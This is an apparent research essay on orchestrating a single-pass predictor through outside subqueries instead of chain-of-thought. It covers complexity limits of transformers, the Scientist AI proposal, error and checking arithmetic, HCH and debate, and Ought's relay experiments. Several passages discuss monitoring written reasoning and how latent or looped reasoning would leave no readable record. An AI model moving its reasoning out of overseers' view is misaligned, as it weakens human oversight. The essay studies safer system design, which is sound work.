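# Splitting hard problems into subqueries for a single-pass predictor: human and proof-checker orchestration in place of chain-of-thought

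## The design: a single-pass predictor questioned step by step from outside

A single-pass predictor is a machine-learning model that answers a question directly, without first writing out intermediate reasoning and reading it back. Most of the strongest language models now write such reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. It becomes part of their own input and helps them a great deal on problems with many dependent steps. Some researchers who want AI systems with no goals of their own have reason to avoid it, because a model that reads its own writing can, at least in principle, steer itself. Questioning the model from outside might keep the benefit. An orchestrator, such as a person or a fixed program, breaks the problem into subqueries, small questions that the predictor can answer directly, and combines the answers.

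### One multiplication, done three ways

A model that must answer 7 × 48 at once has to produce 336 with only the question as input. Any multiplying and adding it does happens in the network's activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next, and leaves no written trace.

A model that can write before answering can calculate 7 × 48 in steps: 7 × 4 = 28, 28 × 10 = 280, 7 × 8 = 56, and 280 + 56 = 336. *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (2026) uses a similar multiplication as a worked example. It represents each step as a function that takes the original problem and the questions and answers so far, and returns the next elementary question. A model that reasons in writing computes this function itself, using its own earlier lines as part of the input.

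A person can play that part. To compute 7 × 48, she asks the model for 7 × 4 and writes down 28. She then asks for 28 × 10, 7 × 8, and finally 280 + 56, which gives 336. If she opens a fresh context for every question, the model adds 280 and 56 without the 7 or the 48 in its context. This is called factored decomposition. Some of the model's outputs still become inputs, as 280 does here, but the person passes them on and can correct or discard them first.

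Current models need little help with 7 × 48, but direct answering fails on longer problems, and the point at which it fails depends on training and even on layout. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) compared two transformers, the kind of network behind nearly all language models. One had ordinary fine-tuning and failed at multi-digit multiplication. The other trained with written steps that were gradually removed, and it ended with perfect accuracy without writing any steps. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026), a small network of 4.8 million parameters learned to multiply pairs of four-digit numbers without any chain of thought. It got 89% of products exactly right when spaces separated the digits, and 1% when they didn't. A low direct-answer score can therefore reflect how a model learned rather than the limit of what one pass through a network can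 do.

For large models, the loss is easiest to see on a task that requires no planning. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers between −99 and 99 to five-letter words, then asked for the sum of the values of some listed words. When told to answer directly, even DeepSeek-V3 (670 billion parameters) and Kimi K2 (about a trillion) could not handle more than six words at 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-R1, the version of V3 that writes out its reasoning before answering, managed over 100. GPT-5 with reasoning, the best model they tested, managed 2,176. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that a sum can in theory be computed in parallel, so their result for current models does not establish a limit of the architecture.

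### One forward pass, or one short answer

Strictly, "single-pass" means one forward pass, in which the input runs through the model's layers once and produces one output. For a language model, that output is a single token, which may be a word, part of a word or a few digits. Loosely, it means the model gives a short answer, possibly several tokens long, without writing out any working first.

The difference between the two is small but real, because an answer of a few tokens takes more than one pass, though far fewer than a page of reasoning. A model reads its first token before writing its second, so if it writes 336 digit by digit, the final 6 already depends on the 33 before it. The network can also use the extra positions for computation. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* traced the carries inside its successful networks and found that, for two of the columns, the carry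 first forms at the position of the neighbouring answer digit.

Most experiments meet only the loose sense. Sinha and colleagues told their models to give the final sum without intermediate tokens, but a sum with a minus sign and three digits may well take more than one token. If a predictor that met the strict sense returned only a single probability, it could not produce 336. It could only rate how likely it is that "7 × 48 = 336" is true, so the orchestrator would also have to propose 336.

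### Why a designer might forbid written reasoning

Self-conditioning is the dependence of a model's later output on its own earlier output. One drawback is that earlier mistakes make later ones more likely, and Sinha and colleagues use the term only for this narrower effect. They had models keep a running total over many turns of conversation, with one new word per turn and all earlier turns in view, and altered the history to make a chosen fraction of the earlier totals wrong. The larger the fraction, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Very large models handled long, correct histories well, but errors in the history still reduced their accuracy. Deleting the earlier turns reduced the problem, and giving every subquery a fresh context also removes those turns.

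The other reason concerns agency, meaning that a system chooses its outputs or actions because of the outcomes it expects from them. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, argue that an agent needs a persistent state to hold its goals and its picture of its own situation. Their proposed non-agentic system therefore keeps no memory between queries. Each query goes to a fresh instance, and identical queries get the same result. They write that someone could turn the system into an agent by feeding its outputs and new observations back into the next query.

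Written reasoning is a similar kind of feedback on a shorter timescale. Early lines of a chain of thought can set up later ones, and training that rewards the final result will favour whatever early lines lead to it. This is the argument for banning chain of thought. The ban is stricter than the rule proposed by Bengio and colleagues, who prohibit memory from one query to the next but allow deliberation within a query.

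Many safety researchers would oppose the ban on chain of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), which Yoshua Bengio himself co-authored, describes readable reasoning as a fragile opportunity for AI safety, and *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) restates the case. Today's models reason in natural language, so a monitor can search the text for an intent to misbehave. On hard enough tasks, models need to write out their reasoning, which makes it difficult to hide. Future changes in training rewards or architecture could make the reasoning unreadable or move it inside the network. On this view, a designer who forbids chain of thought gives up a useful way to monitor the model.

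The evidence on compounding errors doesn't settle the matter either. Sinha and colleagues found that the performance of Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on held steady at turn 100, even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. The researchers suggest two possible causes. These models don't carry their reasoning over from turn to turn, so they may approach each turn afresh. Or reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding results, may have shifted them from continuing the text towards succeeding at the task. If the second explanation is right, the models avoid compounding errors because training oriented them towards outcomes, which the designer of a non-agentic predictor wants to prevent.

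An outside loop leaves its own readable record, the list of subqueries and answers. If each subquery starts in a fresh context, that list contains everything that passed from one step to the next. It does not show what happened inside a step, so how it compares with a monitored chain of thought depends on how small the steps are.

### Who asks the questions

Whoever runs the loop has to split the problem into subqueries, keep track of the answers, check them somehow, and decide when to stop. The woman with the multiplication used her knowledge of long multiplication to split the problem, kept the answers in her notes, judged that 28 looked right, and stopped when she recognized that the last sum was the answer. Other orchestrators divide the work differently.

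| Orchestrator | Split | Memory | Check | Stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person | Chooses each subquery and can change course | Notes, or the person's own head | Own judgement | Own judgement |
| A fixed program | The programmer writes it in advance | Stored variables | None, unless the programmer adds one | The programmer writes it in advance |
| A search procedure with a proof checker | The predictor suggests each step; the search picks where to apply it | A record of open goals | The proof checker accepts or rejects each step | No goals remain, or the budget runs out |
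| Another model | The model makes it up as it goes | Its context, or files | Its own assessment | Its own assessment |

A fixed program suits problems that somebody already knows how to split. *Factored Cognition*, a primer by the research organisation Ought on breaking reasoning into many small, mostly independent tasks, calls programs that describe how to break a task down "recipes". Long multiplication has a recipe, but an open research question usually doesn't, so a person who improvises the split contributes insight as well as clerical labour.

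In formal mathematics, each subquery is a goal, a statement that still needs proof. The predictor answers with a tactic, a command that closes the goal or turns it into simpler ones. A proof checker such as Lean then mechanically accepts or rejects the step, and a separate search procedure decides which open goal to try next and when to give up. Because the predictor proposes the tactics, it influences the course of the work more than a predictor that answers a person's questions, although each tactic must pass the checker.

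Using another model as the orchestrator saves the most human time. But it raises the original worry again, this time about the orchestrator, because a model that reads its own earlier plans before planning the next subquery is conditioning on its own output.

Splitting the problem for the model may achieve little if the model still has to keep track of earlier results. In the running-total experiment, Sinha and colleagues did the splitting, one word at a time, but left each model to find the current total among its own earlier answers. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but even the best of that group, Qwen3-32B, had less than an even chance of a faultless run within 15 turns. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports a similar problem in a simpler task, where the model writes a counter and reads it back at every step. Inserting blocks of text into the context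 hurt the counter far more than it hurt the processing of each item. An orchestrator that stores the total itself and passes in only the current value removes that source of failure.

The check matters because even rare errors add up over a long run, as a formula from Sinha and colleagues shows. Suppose that each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and that nobody corrects mistakes. A run of *t* steps is then faultless with probability *p*^*t*, which falls to *s* after about ln *s* ÷ ln *p* steps. At 99% accuracy per step, the chance of a faultless run falls to 50% after about 69 steps. At 99.9%, this takes about 693 steps. Sinha and colleagues offer this as an idealisation, since real accuracy drifts over a run, but the same arithmetic applies to an outside loop that accepts every answer unchecked. A reliable check improves the odds because the orchestrator can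 reject a bad step and ask again.

### Scientist AI

The main current proposal that uses these ideas is Scientist AI, from Bengio and colleagues at the research institute Mila and at LawZero, which he founded to work on safer AI. The 2025 paper argued for it in words. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) formulates it mathematically. The three parts relevant here are a Predictor, an Explainer and a Scaffold.

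The Predictor takes a statement *y* and a context *x* and returns *Q*(*y* | *x*), its estimate of the probability that *y* is true given *x*. Its training target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from a prior and a fixed body of data. The data separate measurements and proven results from mere claims. No part of training may reward the Predictor for the consequences of its answers. The Predictor is also stateless, meaning that its output depends only on the current query and that it keeps no writable memory between queries.

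The Predictor can answer in two ways, which Bengio and colleagues name after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast and slow thinking. In "system 1" mode, the network returns its estimate directly. The 2025 paper compares these answers to human intuition, since they can be incoherent and are prone to bias. In "system 2" mode, a second trained component, the Explainer, proposes statements relevant to the query, the Predictor estimates how likely they are to be true, and the system averages over the results.

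For example, let *y* be a conjecture and *x* the axioms, and suppose that the direct estimate is 0.6. The Explainer proposes a lemma, *z*. The Predictor gives the lemma a probability of 0.9, and gives the conjecture 0.95 if the lemma holds and 0.2 if it doesn't. Sampling the truth of *z* many times and averaging gives about 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.875. A real query would work the same way with several sets of statements, perhaps in chains, and the statements also serve as an explanation that a person can read. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues compared the planned explanations to the written reasoning of OpenAI's o1 and o3 models, except that the statements in an explanation would have to be jointly probable.

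The Scaffold is the surrounding code that calls the Predictor and other tools and decides what to release. One of its tools, a Guardrail, uses the Predictor to estimate how much releasing an answer would raise the odds of a specified harm, and withholds the answer if the increase reaches a threshold. The Scaffold's choices have to follow explicit, audited criteria, and any agency the system needs belongs in the Scaffold. *AI Safety* (2026), an outside account of the proposal, describes a scaffold that receives the goal, develops a plan and proposes actions while the Predictor forecasts their consequences. Bengio and colleagues note in the 2026 paper that the whole system may therefore be agentic even if the Predictor is not, and their safety theorem does not cover agentic scaffolds.

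The Explainer does the job the woman did in the multiplication example, choosing which intermediate steps the Predictor considers, and is a learned alternative to human decomposition. Scientist AI as published therefore still uses intermediate reasoning, but it requires each step to be a statement with a probability attached. A design in which a person, a recipe or a proof search splits the problem is stricter, because no learned component proposes the steps, except where the predictor suggests its own tactics.

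Bengio and colleagues don't require that much, and the stricter rule has drawbacks. The Explainer needs no human labour, and during training its proposals also let the Predictor learn about facts that nobody observed directly. A designer could perhaps keep the Explainer for training and replace it with a person afterwards, losing only the averaging at run time.

There is also no finished Scientist AI on which to test the substitution. The 2026 paper sets out requirements and proves results about systems that would meet them, but it gives no complete algorithm for the step that separates facts from claims. Experiments on outside decomposition have to use ordinary language models instructed to answer briefly, whereas the authors say their Predictor would not start from a pre-trained language model. We can only guess how far results from these models would apply to the Predictor.

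### How much ability comes back

Scores from different experiments are hard to compare, because models and tasks differ. One measure that helps is the share of the gap recovered:

share of the gap recovered = (score with the outside loop − single-pass score) ÷ (chain-of-thought score − single-pass score)

All three scores must come from the same model on the same tasks. Suppose a model gets 30% of a problem set right when it answers directly, 80% when it reasons in writing, and 65% when somebody questions it step by step. The gap between direct answers and written reasoning is 50 points, and the loop recovers 35 of them, so the share is 70%. The share is above 100% if the loop does better than chain of thought, and below zero if it does worse than direct answering.

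The ratio is misleading when the gap is small. With scores of 30%, 34% and 33%, it is 75%, but the gain is only three points. It also depends on which chain of thought sets the upper mark. A model that writes a few steps because a prompt asks for them is a much weaker comparison than one with long training in reasoning. Finally, the ratio doesn't separate the predictor's ability from that of the person who splits the problem. If that person has in effect solved the problem while splitting it, the score rises even though the predictor contributed little.

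The first question about the design is how much of the capability of chain-of-thought an outside loop can recover, and on which kinds of problem. The second is how much human time it takes. In a test by Sinha and colleagues, GPT-5 added up 2,176 numbers in a single response. A person who posed each addition as a subquery, at ten seconds each, would need about six hours. The third question is whether keeping a system's memory outside the network makes it any less of an agent. This isn't obvious, because a predictor that never reads its own reasoning may still be part of a loop that remembers, plans and pursues a goal.

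## What theory says an outside loop can restore

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each layer uses only the output of the one below, so one result can build on another only as many times as there are layers. A longer input adds positions to process in parallel, but no layers. Theorems in complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources they need, describe what a transformer can compute in a single pass and what more it can compute when someone splits the work into steps.

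### The limit on one pass

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proved that a single pass can only solve problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of logic gates can solve at a fixed depth, however long the input, with a number of gates that grows only polynomially with the input length n (like n² or n³ rather than 2ⁿ). The gates are AND, OR, NOT and majority, which outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1, and each may take any number of inputs. The proof assumes that the network stores each number with about log n bits for an input of n tokens, enough to point to any position in the text. Chiang's *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) proved the same limit for precision far beyond anything practical.

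The argument replaces each part of each layer with a small circuit. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) explains that attention needs majority gates because it averages n numbers, and that a fixed number of such layers still has a fixed total depth.

TC⁰ contains sorting, multiplication, division and the addition of a long list of numbers, so in principle neither multi-digit multiplication nor the dictionary sums of Sinha and colleagues are beyond a single pass. Failures on such tasks can come from training. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives another case, in which small transformers answering directly reached only 25% accuracy on a task that a TC⁰ circuit can solve perfectly, because training never produced that circuit.

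According to Merrill and Sabharwal, the problems outside TC⁰ include planning and solving linear equations exactly, if some standard conjectures hold. They stress that these limits are asymptotic, meaning they apply once the input is long enough, and a network may handle short cases easily.

He and colleagues prove that a procedure with a fixed number of passes, and only similarly shallow processing between them, stays within the same limit. A predictor that answers in a few tokens, and so is single-pass only in the loose sense, is therefore still confined to TC⁰. So is an orchestrator who always asks ten subqueries, however large the problem, and does no long calculation herself. The number of passes has to grow with the input to exceed this limit. The theorem also covers Jev, a one-pass transformer that TypeSafe AI introduced in September 2026 and that returns a probability for every possible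 answer. He and colleagues expect a single pass to manage tasks such as classification and routing, which are Jev's intended uses.

### What written steps add

In a chain of thought, the model runs one more pass for each new token, and that pass can use all the earlier tokens. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how much this adds to what a transformer can compute, for chains of different lengths.

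| Steps before the answer, for an input of length n | What a transformer can then solve | Is the gain over a single pass proven? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ | |
| About log n | Only problems that need no more than logarithmic memory | No; nobody has found a problem where it helps |
| About n | All regular languages, and some others | Only if TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the class P | Only if TC⁰ ≠ P |

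Regular languages are the patterns that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognise by reading the input once. NC¹ contains the problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with a depth that grows like the logarithm of the input length. P contains the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, including most of those people regard as practically computable.

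The limits in the table are theorems, but, as Kolaitis and Sengupta point out, nobody has proved that TC⁰ differs from NC¹, or even from P. If TC⁰ and P were equal, a single pass through a wide enough network could in principle do whatever a polynomially long chain can. Complexity theorists widely believe that the classes differ.

The conjecture is unnecessary in one setting, where the network stores its numbers with a fixed number of bits, as real networks do. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows that a single pass can then compute only what AC⁰ circuits can, where AC⁰ is TC⁰ without majority gates. Such circuits provably cannot compute parity, which is whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. With T written steps, the same kind of network can compute anything that a circuit of T gates can, including parity.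 Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on serial tasks such as repeated squaring. A shallow network was enough with a chain, but without one the networks needed great depth or failed.

All the positive results show only that suitable weights exist, not that training finds them. Merrill and Sabharwal's results also assume slightly idealised attention and normalisation.

Nobody knows where the theoretical limit lies for ordinary mathematics problems, but experiments give some idea of what a single pass loses. He and colleagues tested four open models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on the MATH-500 benchmark. They let each model reason about a problem, then replaced the reasoning with filler before the model answered. Accuracy fell by 52 to 60 percentage points, to between 13% and 33%. The largest model solved the most problems without its reasoning, but reasoning added about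 the same amount at every size. Some of the drop may be unrelated to serial depth, because these models had learned to answer after reasoning and had no practice answering after filler.

The steps don't have to be in words. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) reviews work on looped transformers, which run the same layers repeatedly on their internal numbers. In theory, they can match a chain of thought using as many repetitions as the chain has steps. They are a poor choice for a designer who worries about self-conditioning, because the network still feeds its results back to itself and no longer leaves a readable record.

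### Five cards and a long list of instructions

Suppose five cards lie in a row, in the order ABCDE, and each instruction in a long list rearranges them. If the first instruction swaps the first two cards and the second moves the first card to the end, the row becomes BACDE and then ACDEB. In the opposite order, the same instructions give BCDEA and then CBDEA. Because the order of the instructions matters, the final row can't be found by adding up how many cards were moved, as it could if every instruction only moved cards from the front to the end.

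Each instruction is a permutation, and following the list means composing the permutations. For five objects, this problem is as hard as any in NC¹. TC⁰ circuits can solve it for four objects or fewer, but they can solve it for five only if TC⁰ and NC¹ are the same class.

He and colleagues tested small transformers on a version with 60 possible arrangements, so a random guess is right one time in 60. Networks that wrote down the current arrangement after every instruction were always right on lists of up to 128 instructions. When the researchers replaced the written steps with filler, accuracy fell to chance. Networks without written steps lost track partway through a long list. Those with two layers followed about 8 instructions, those with four followed about 30, and those with eight followed about 110. Because this is far more than one instruction per layer, these networks must combine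 several at once.

An outside loop can replace the written steps. A short program stores the current row in a variable and sends it to the predictor with the next instruction. For example, it sends ACDEB and "swap the first two cards", receives CADEB, overwrites the variable with that answer, and repeats the process for the next instruction. The predictor never receives the rest of the list or how the cards reached their current order. There are 120 possible rows and 120 possible instructions, so a predictor that answers all 14,400 subqueries correctly will get every list right, whatever its length. The predictor does get its previous answer back, but only as five letters, without any reasoning.

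The right size for a subquery depends on what the predictor has learned as well as on its depth. He and colleagues also trained networks to write only every second running arrangement, or fewer, so that each pass had to combine two or more instructions. Accuracy stayed at chance, although this was well within what a four-layer network had managed elsewhere. The difference is probably that the networks that followed 30 instructions had received the correct arrangement at every position during training. An orchestrator should therefore test how large a step the predictor can take.

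The loop might even do better than chain of thought. He et al. gave Qwen3-32B the same puzzle in words, as a series of object rotations. When it reasoned in writing, it solved 62% of the problems with four rotations and 29% of those with eight, while no Qwen3 model got above 3% without reasoning. They didn't test single rotations, but if a model could do each one with 99% accuracy, a loop would solve about 92% of the eight-rotation problems.

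*Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) shows that the same method works for any algorithm. Schuurmans connected an unmodified language model, Flan-U-PaLM 540B, to an outside store of named values. A simple loop takes the next prompt from the store, fills in the current values, sends it to the model and saves the answer. With the right prompts, the system becomes a universal Turing machine, which can run any program given enough time and memory. The machine he chose has 15 states and reads two symbols, so the model has to handle at most 30 situations, and he checked that it handled them all.

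Retrieving a stored value takes more steps for a model that simulates such a machine through chain of thought than for a program with an outside store, which can look the value up directly. In the construction that Kolaitis and Sengupta describe, the model has to add up all the machine's past movements to find its current place in memory, search its own text for the last time it was there, and read what it wrote.

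An outside store becomes more useful as the input gets longer. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that no single transformer with fixed weights and fixed precision can do arithmetic on inputs of unlimited length, even with chain of thought. Extra precision doesn't fully solve the problem, because in a network with k layers, changing any one token other than the last in a text of length n alters the output by at most a constant times (ln n)^(k−1)/n, which shrinks towards zero as the text gets longer. Merrill and Sabharwal's result about P avoids the fixed-precision limit because their networks gain precision as the text grows. Qiao and colleagues show that fixed-precision transformers can run any algorithm if they have a memory, simple tools and a loop.

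*Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) objects to Schuurmans's result because the outside parser does part of the computation. That isn't a problem for a designer who wants control outside the model, but it matters when judging how much the predictor contributes. A person with pencil and paper can already run any algorithm, so a loop that includes one is universal even if the predictor contributes nothing. Schuurmans limited the outside code to simple pattern matching for this reason. A program that can rearrange five cards by itself doesn't need a predictor. The predictor is useful when a step takes knowledge or judgement that nobody can program, and complexity classes don't measure that.

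Within those terms, though, outside questioning can solve the same problems as a chain of thought. If the orchestrator makes a polynomial number of calls and does only polynomial-time work between them, the loop can solve every problem in P, one small step per call. It can solve no others, because an ordinary computer could simulate the whole arrangement in polynomial time. A chain of thought of polynomial length can also solve exactly the problems in P.

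### Rounds that extra copies cannot save

Running many copies of the predictor at once shortens the wait only up to a point. Suppose a problem needs D steps, each of which depends on the one before, and one pass can complete at most L of them. Copies in the same round all start from the same results, so each round extends the chain of finished steps by at most L. The problem therefore takes at least D/L successive rounds, however many copies run in each. The same bound applies to chain of thought, with tokens in place of rounds.

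*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) uses Rule 110 as an example. Rule 110 starts with a row of cells, each on or off, and eight rules determine each cell in the next row from the old cell and its two neighbours. Nobody knows a general shortcut to a distant row. If one pass can compute at most 20 rows, reaching row 10,000 takes at least 500 rounds. Extra copies of the predictor can divide the cells between them, but none can start on row 21 before row 20 exists.

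D has to be the length of the shortest possible chain, which may be much shorter than the obvious one. A list of 1,024 card instructions can be applied one by one, but merging them in pairs is faster. One copy combines the first two instructions into a single rearrangement while another combines the next two, and so on. This leaves 512 rearrangements, then 256, and after ten rounds just one. The total is 1,023 calls, about the same as applying them one by one, but the wait is about a hundredth as long. No copy sees the whole list, so this is also a clean case of factored decomposition.

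Half of the copies could also work out the second part of a problem from every possible midpoint, and the orchestrator would keep the result whose midpoint turned out to be correct. Five cards give only 120 possible midpoints, but a row of 300 cells gives 2³⁰⁰, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. "However many copies" therefore means any number that someone could actually run.

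For problems that mix serial and parallel work, Liu and colleagues cite Amdahl's law from computer engineering. If a tenth of the work must happen in sequence, adding parallel copies can make the whole at most ten times faster.

How often this matters depends on the problems. Liu and colleagues suggest that mathematical question answering, physical simulation and sequential decision-making are all inherently serial, meaning that no practical number of processors can cut the time to a power of log n. (Composing permutations is not serial in this sense, because it can be done with the tree.) Their claim assumes that some problems in P have no such fast parallel solution, which is also unproved. It also concerns the general case, and some instances may be easier. In their example, a player can fill in many blanks of an easy Sudoku independently, while each blank in a hard one depends on others.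 An orchestrator may meet mostly easy cases, or may accept an approximate answer that takes fewer steps.

### Errors, and what a check buys

So far this section has assumed that the predictor makes no mistakes. If each step has an independent chance e of going wrong, n unchecked steps all succeed with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, a formula from Sinha and colleagues. At an error rate of 0.1%, a run of 1,000 steps succeeds about 37% of the time. For a 90% chance of success, the error rate would have to be about one in 10,000 for a run of 1,000 steps, and about one in ten million for a run of a million. Arranging the steps in a tree doesn't help. The tree of card instructions takes only ten rounds, but all 1,023 calls have to be right, and at 0.1% error the chance of that is 36%.

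Checking every step greatly improves these odds. Suppose a predictor gets each of 20 steps right only half the time, and a perfect checker accepts or rejects each answer. The orchestrator repeats each step until the checker accepts it, which takes two calls per step on average, or about 40 for the whole run. Fewer than one run in 200 takes more than 60. If the only check comes at the end, all 20 steps must be right in the same attempt, which takes about a million (2²⁰) attempts on average, each taking 20 calls. In general, if each of n steps succeeds with probability p, step-by-step checking takes n/p calls on average, while checking only at the end takes 1/pⁿ attempts of n calls each.

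This arithmetic assumes that retries are independent. The Predictor that Bengio and colleagues propose gives the same output for identical queries, so an orchestrator would have to reword the question or work through a list of candidate answers. Steps also differ in difficulty, and the hardest one can account for most of the calls. If 19 steps succeed half the time and the last succeeds once in 1,000 tries, the average number of calls rises from 40 to 1,038. If the predictor can never do the last step, checking its answers doesn't help.

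An imperfect checker lets some errors through, and these still accumulate over many steps. Suppose it accepts 1% of wrong answers and all correct ones. With a predictor that is right half the time, a 20-step run is then right about 82% of the time, and a 1,000-step run almost never. On long runs, the same checker helps a good predictor much more. If the predictor errs in 0.1% of steps, the checker raises the chance of a faultless 1,000-step run from 37% to 99%.

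Checking is only practical if it is easier than solving. According to He and colleagues, a one-pass checker can grade a step if a shallow computation can derive it from the problem and a few earlier steps. Each rearrangement of the five cards meets this condition. The checker can also examine all the steps of a finished record in parallel, so checking adds few rounds. But a one-pass checker can't grade a step that skips a long stretch of dependent reasoning. If the record contains only the final answer, verifying it in one pass would require being able to solve the problem in one pass.

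If no checker exists, an orchestrator can ask the same subquery several times and take a vote, as researchers have done on a million-step task. Even a perfect checker may test only whether a step is correct, so a proof checker will accept valid steps that don't help complete the proof.

### A tree of people who consult copies of themselves

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described an extreme version of outside decomposition in *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018). In it, a person has a machine that answers questions exactly as she would if she had such a machine herself. Asking it a question is in effect asking a copy of herself, who can ask further copies, and so on, which forms a tree of people with the original question at the top. Christiano called this HCH, which stands for "Humans Consulting HCH". He thought it was the best precise model he had of a person's "enlightened judgment",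 though a problematic one.

One problem is that the definition may not determine a single answer. In a comment under Christiano's post, a reader points out that many different machines might fit it, some of them weird. For example, if everyone in the tree passes the question on and repeats the reply, any answer is consistent with the definition. Limiting the tree's depth removes this problem, because the people at the bottom have to answer for themselves.

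To work out what such a tree could compute, theorists treat each person as a faultless computer that can carry out any polynomial-time procedure. The tree can then evaluate a statement such as "for every x there is a y such that for every z…", where each variable is either true or false and the statement ends in a simple formula. The person at the top asks one copy about the case where x is true and another about the case where x is false. Since the statement begins with "for every", she answers yes only if both copies do. The copies handle y in the same way, except that "there is" needs only one yes. At the bottom, every variable has a value, so the copies there can evaluate the formula directly.

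This problem is as hard as any in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with polynomial memory and unlimited time, so a tree of polynomial depth can solve everything in PSPACE. It cannot solve anything beyond PSPACE, because a single computer could explore the tree one branch at a time, remembering only the path to its current place.

In *AI Safety via Debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) analyzed a related proposal in which two AI systems argue opposite sides and a human judges. They found that if both systems play perfectly, a polynomial-time judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the same class as before. Debate needs far less human work than the full tree because the judge follows only the one branch the debaters choose to argue over. But it relies on debaters that try to win, which a designer of non-agentic systems wants to avoid.

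Evan Hubinger's *Weak HCH accesses EXP* goes further by allowing the tree to be exponentially deep. EXP is the class of problems that a computer can solve in exponential time. The proof simulates a Turing machine by having a person work out what the machine is doing at step i by asking copies of themselves about earlier steps. The run may last 2ⁿ steps, but a step's number takes only about n binary digits to write, so each question stays short enough for one person. Mathematicians have proved that EXP is larger than P, so some problems in EXP cannot be solved in polynomial time. PSPACE is also conjectured to be larger than P, but this has not been proved.

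These results show what is possible in principle, assuming more people than anyone could assemble, none of whom tire or make mistakes. A statement with 100 variables has about 10³⁰ cases at the bottom of its tree. With a budget of 100 subqueries, the same method can handle five variables. Christiano's wider plan is to train a model to imitate the tree, which removes the need for so many people but depends on the training working. An error rate of one in a billion would leave 10²¹ wrong answers among the 10³⁰, and in a tree of "for every" and "there is", some of them could change the result at the top.

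Polynomial limits also allow procedures that no one could carry out by hand. A procedure that takes n⁵ steps counts as efficient, but it needs 10¹⁵ steps for an input of length 1,000. In all these proofs, the mathematician supplies the recipe for splitting the problem, such as fixing the next variable or going back one step. So the theorems don't establish how well people can split a problem when no recipe is given.

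## Experiments in which people split problems for other people

Between 2018 and 2020, Ought ran experiments without AI to find out how well people split problems when they have no set procedure to follow. Each participant worked on a small part of a larger task, with little time and often knowing little about the rest, and Ought looked at whether their combined work solved the task.

### The factored cognition hypothesis

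The experiments tested the factored cognition hypothesis, the idea that people can solve complex cognitive tasks by repeatedly splitting them into smaller subtasks until every piece is easy. A cognitive task is one whose goal is information or an answer, such as analysing a dataset or summarising a story. The pieces have to be self-contained, so that someone can finish one without knowing what it is for. A person working on one piece of a hard physics problem, for example, need not know that it concerns physics. In ordinary teamwork, by contrast, everyone usually knows what the project is.

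Ought explains the idea with a thought experiment in which a person has 15 minutes to answer a question but can delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies of herself. Each copy also has 15 minutes, but works so fast that the person gets the answer immediately. The copies could each delegate to 100 more copies, and so on, much as in Christiano's HCH. One layer of copies adds up to about 25 hours of work, and two layers to about 2,500 hours. Ought left open which tasks, if any, could not be done this way.

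A person with 10 or 15 minutes and no background is a rough stand-in for a single-pass predictor, because both have general ability but can't build up an understanding of the problem over days. If every contribution comes from a new person, only what people write down passes from one step to the next.

In ten minutes, a person can work through a long chain of dependent steps, make notes and reread them. A single-pass predictor can't do this, so a way of splitting a problem that works for people may leave pieces that are still too large for the predictor. On the other hand, people read slowly and most know little outside their own field, whereas a language model can process several pages in one pass and has some information about almost every subject.

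The experiments also differ from the design in who sees the whole problem. In the design, the orchestrator can work on the same problem for hours and see every answer, and only the predictor has a narrow view. In Ought's relay, nobody had more than ten minutes, including the people who decided how to split the work. This is much harder, so a failure there is only partial evidence against the design.

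### Forty problems in ten-minute turns

The relay ran from September to November 2018, with 103 volunteer programmers. The first player received a problem from Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming puzzles, and had ten minutes to write notes in a shared document and code in a shared editor. Then a new player, who had seen none of the work, took over both. Work on a problem ended when someone computed the correct answer, which the website verifies automatically. One of the simpler problems is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers.

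The volunteers started 40 problems, 25 of which had chains of more than five people. They solved four in 48 hours of total work. Ought estimated that one of its players working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per problem, or 13 to 60 hours for all 40. The average problem received 72 minutes of relay work, so some may have gone unsolved because they ran out of players. That doesn't explain the longest chain, in which 41 players spent nearly seven hours on a problem called Pandigital Step Numbers without solving it.

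They probably failed because of a single wrong line of code, which reached the last player uncorrected. A wrong answer on Project Euler doesn't show where the mistake is, and ten minutes was too little time to search a long program that the player had never seen. In terms of the earlier arithmetic on errors, the relay had a perfect check on the final answer but none on the steps. Another chain, on a problem called A Scoop of Blancmange, came within one hundred-millionth of the right answer after 13 attempts, but that still counts as unsolved.

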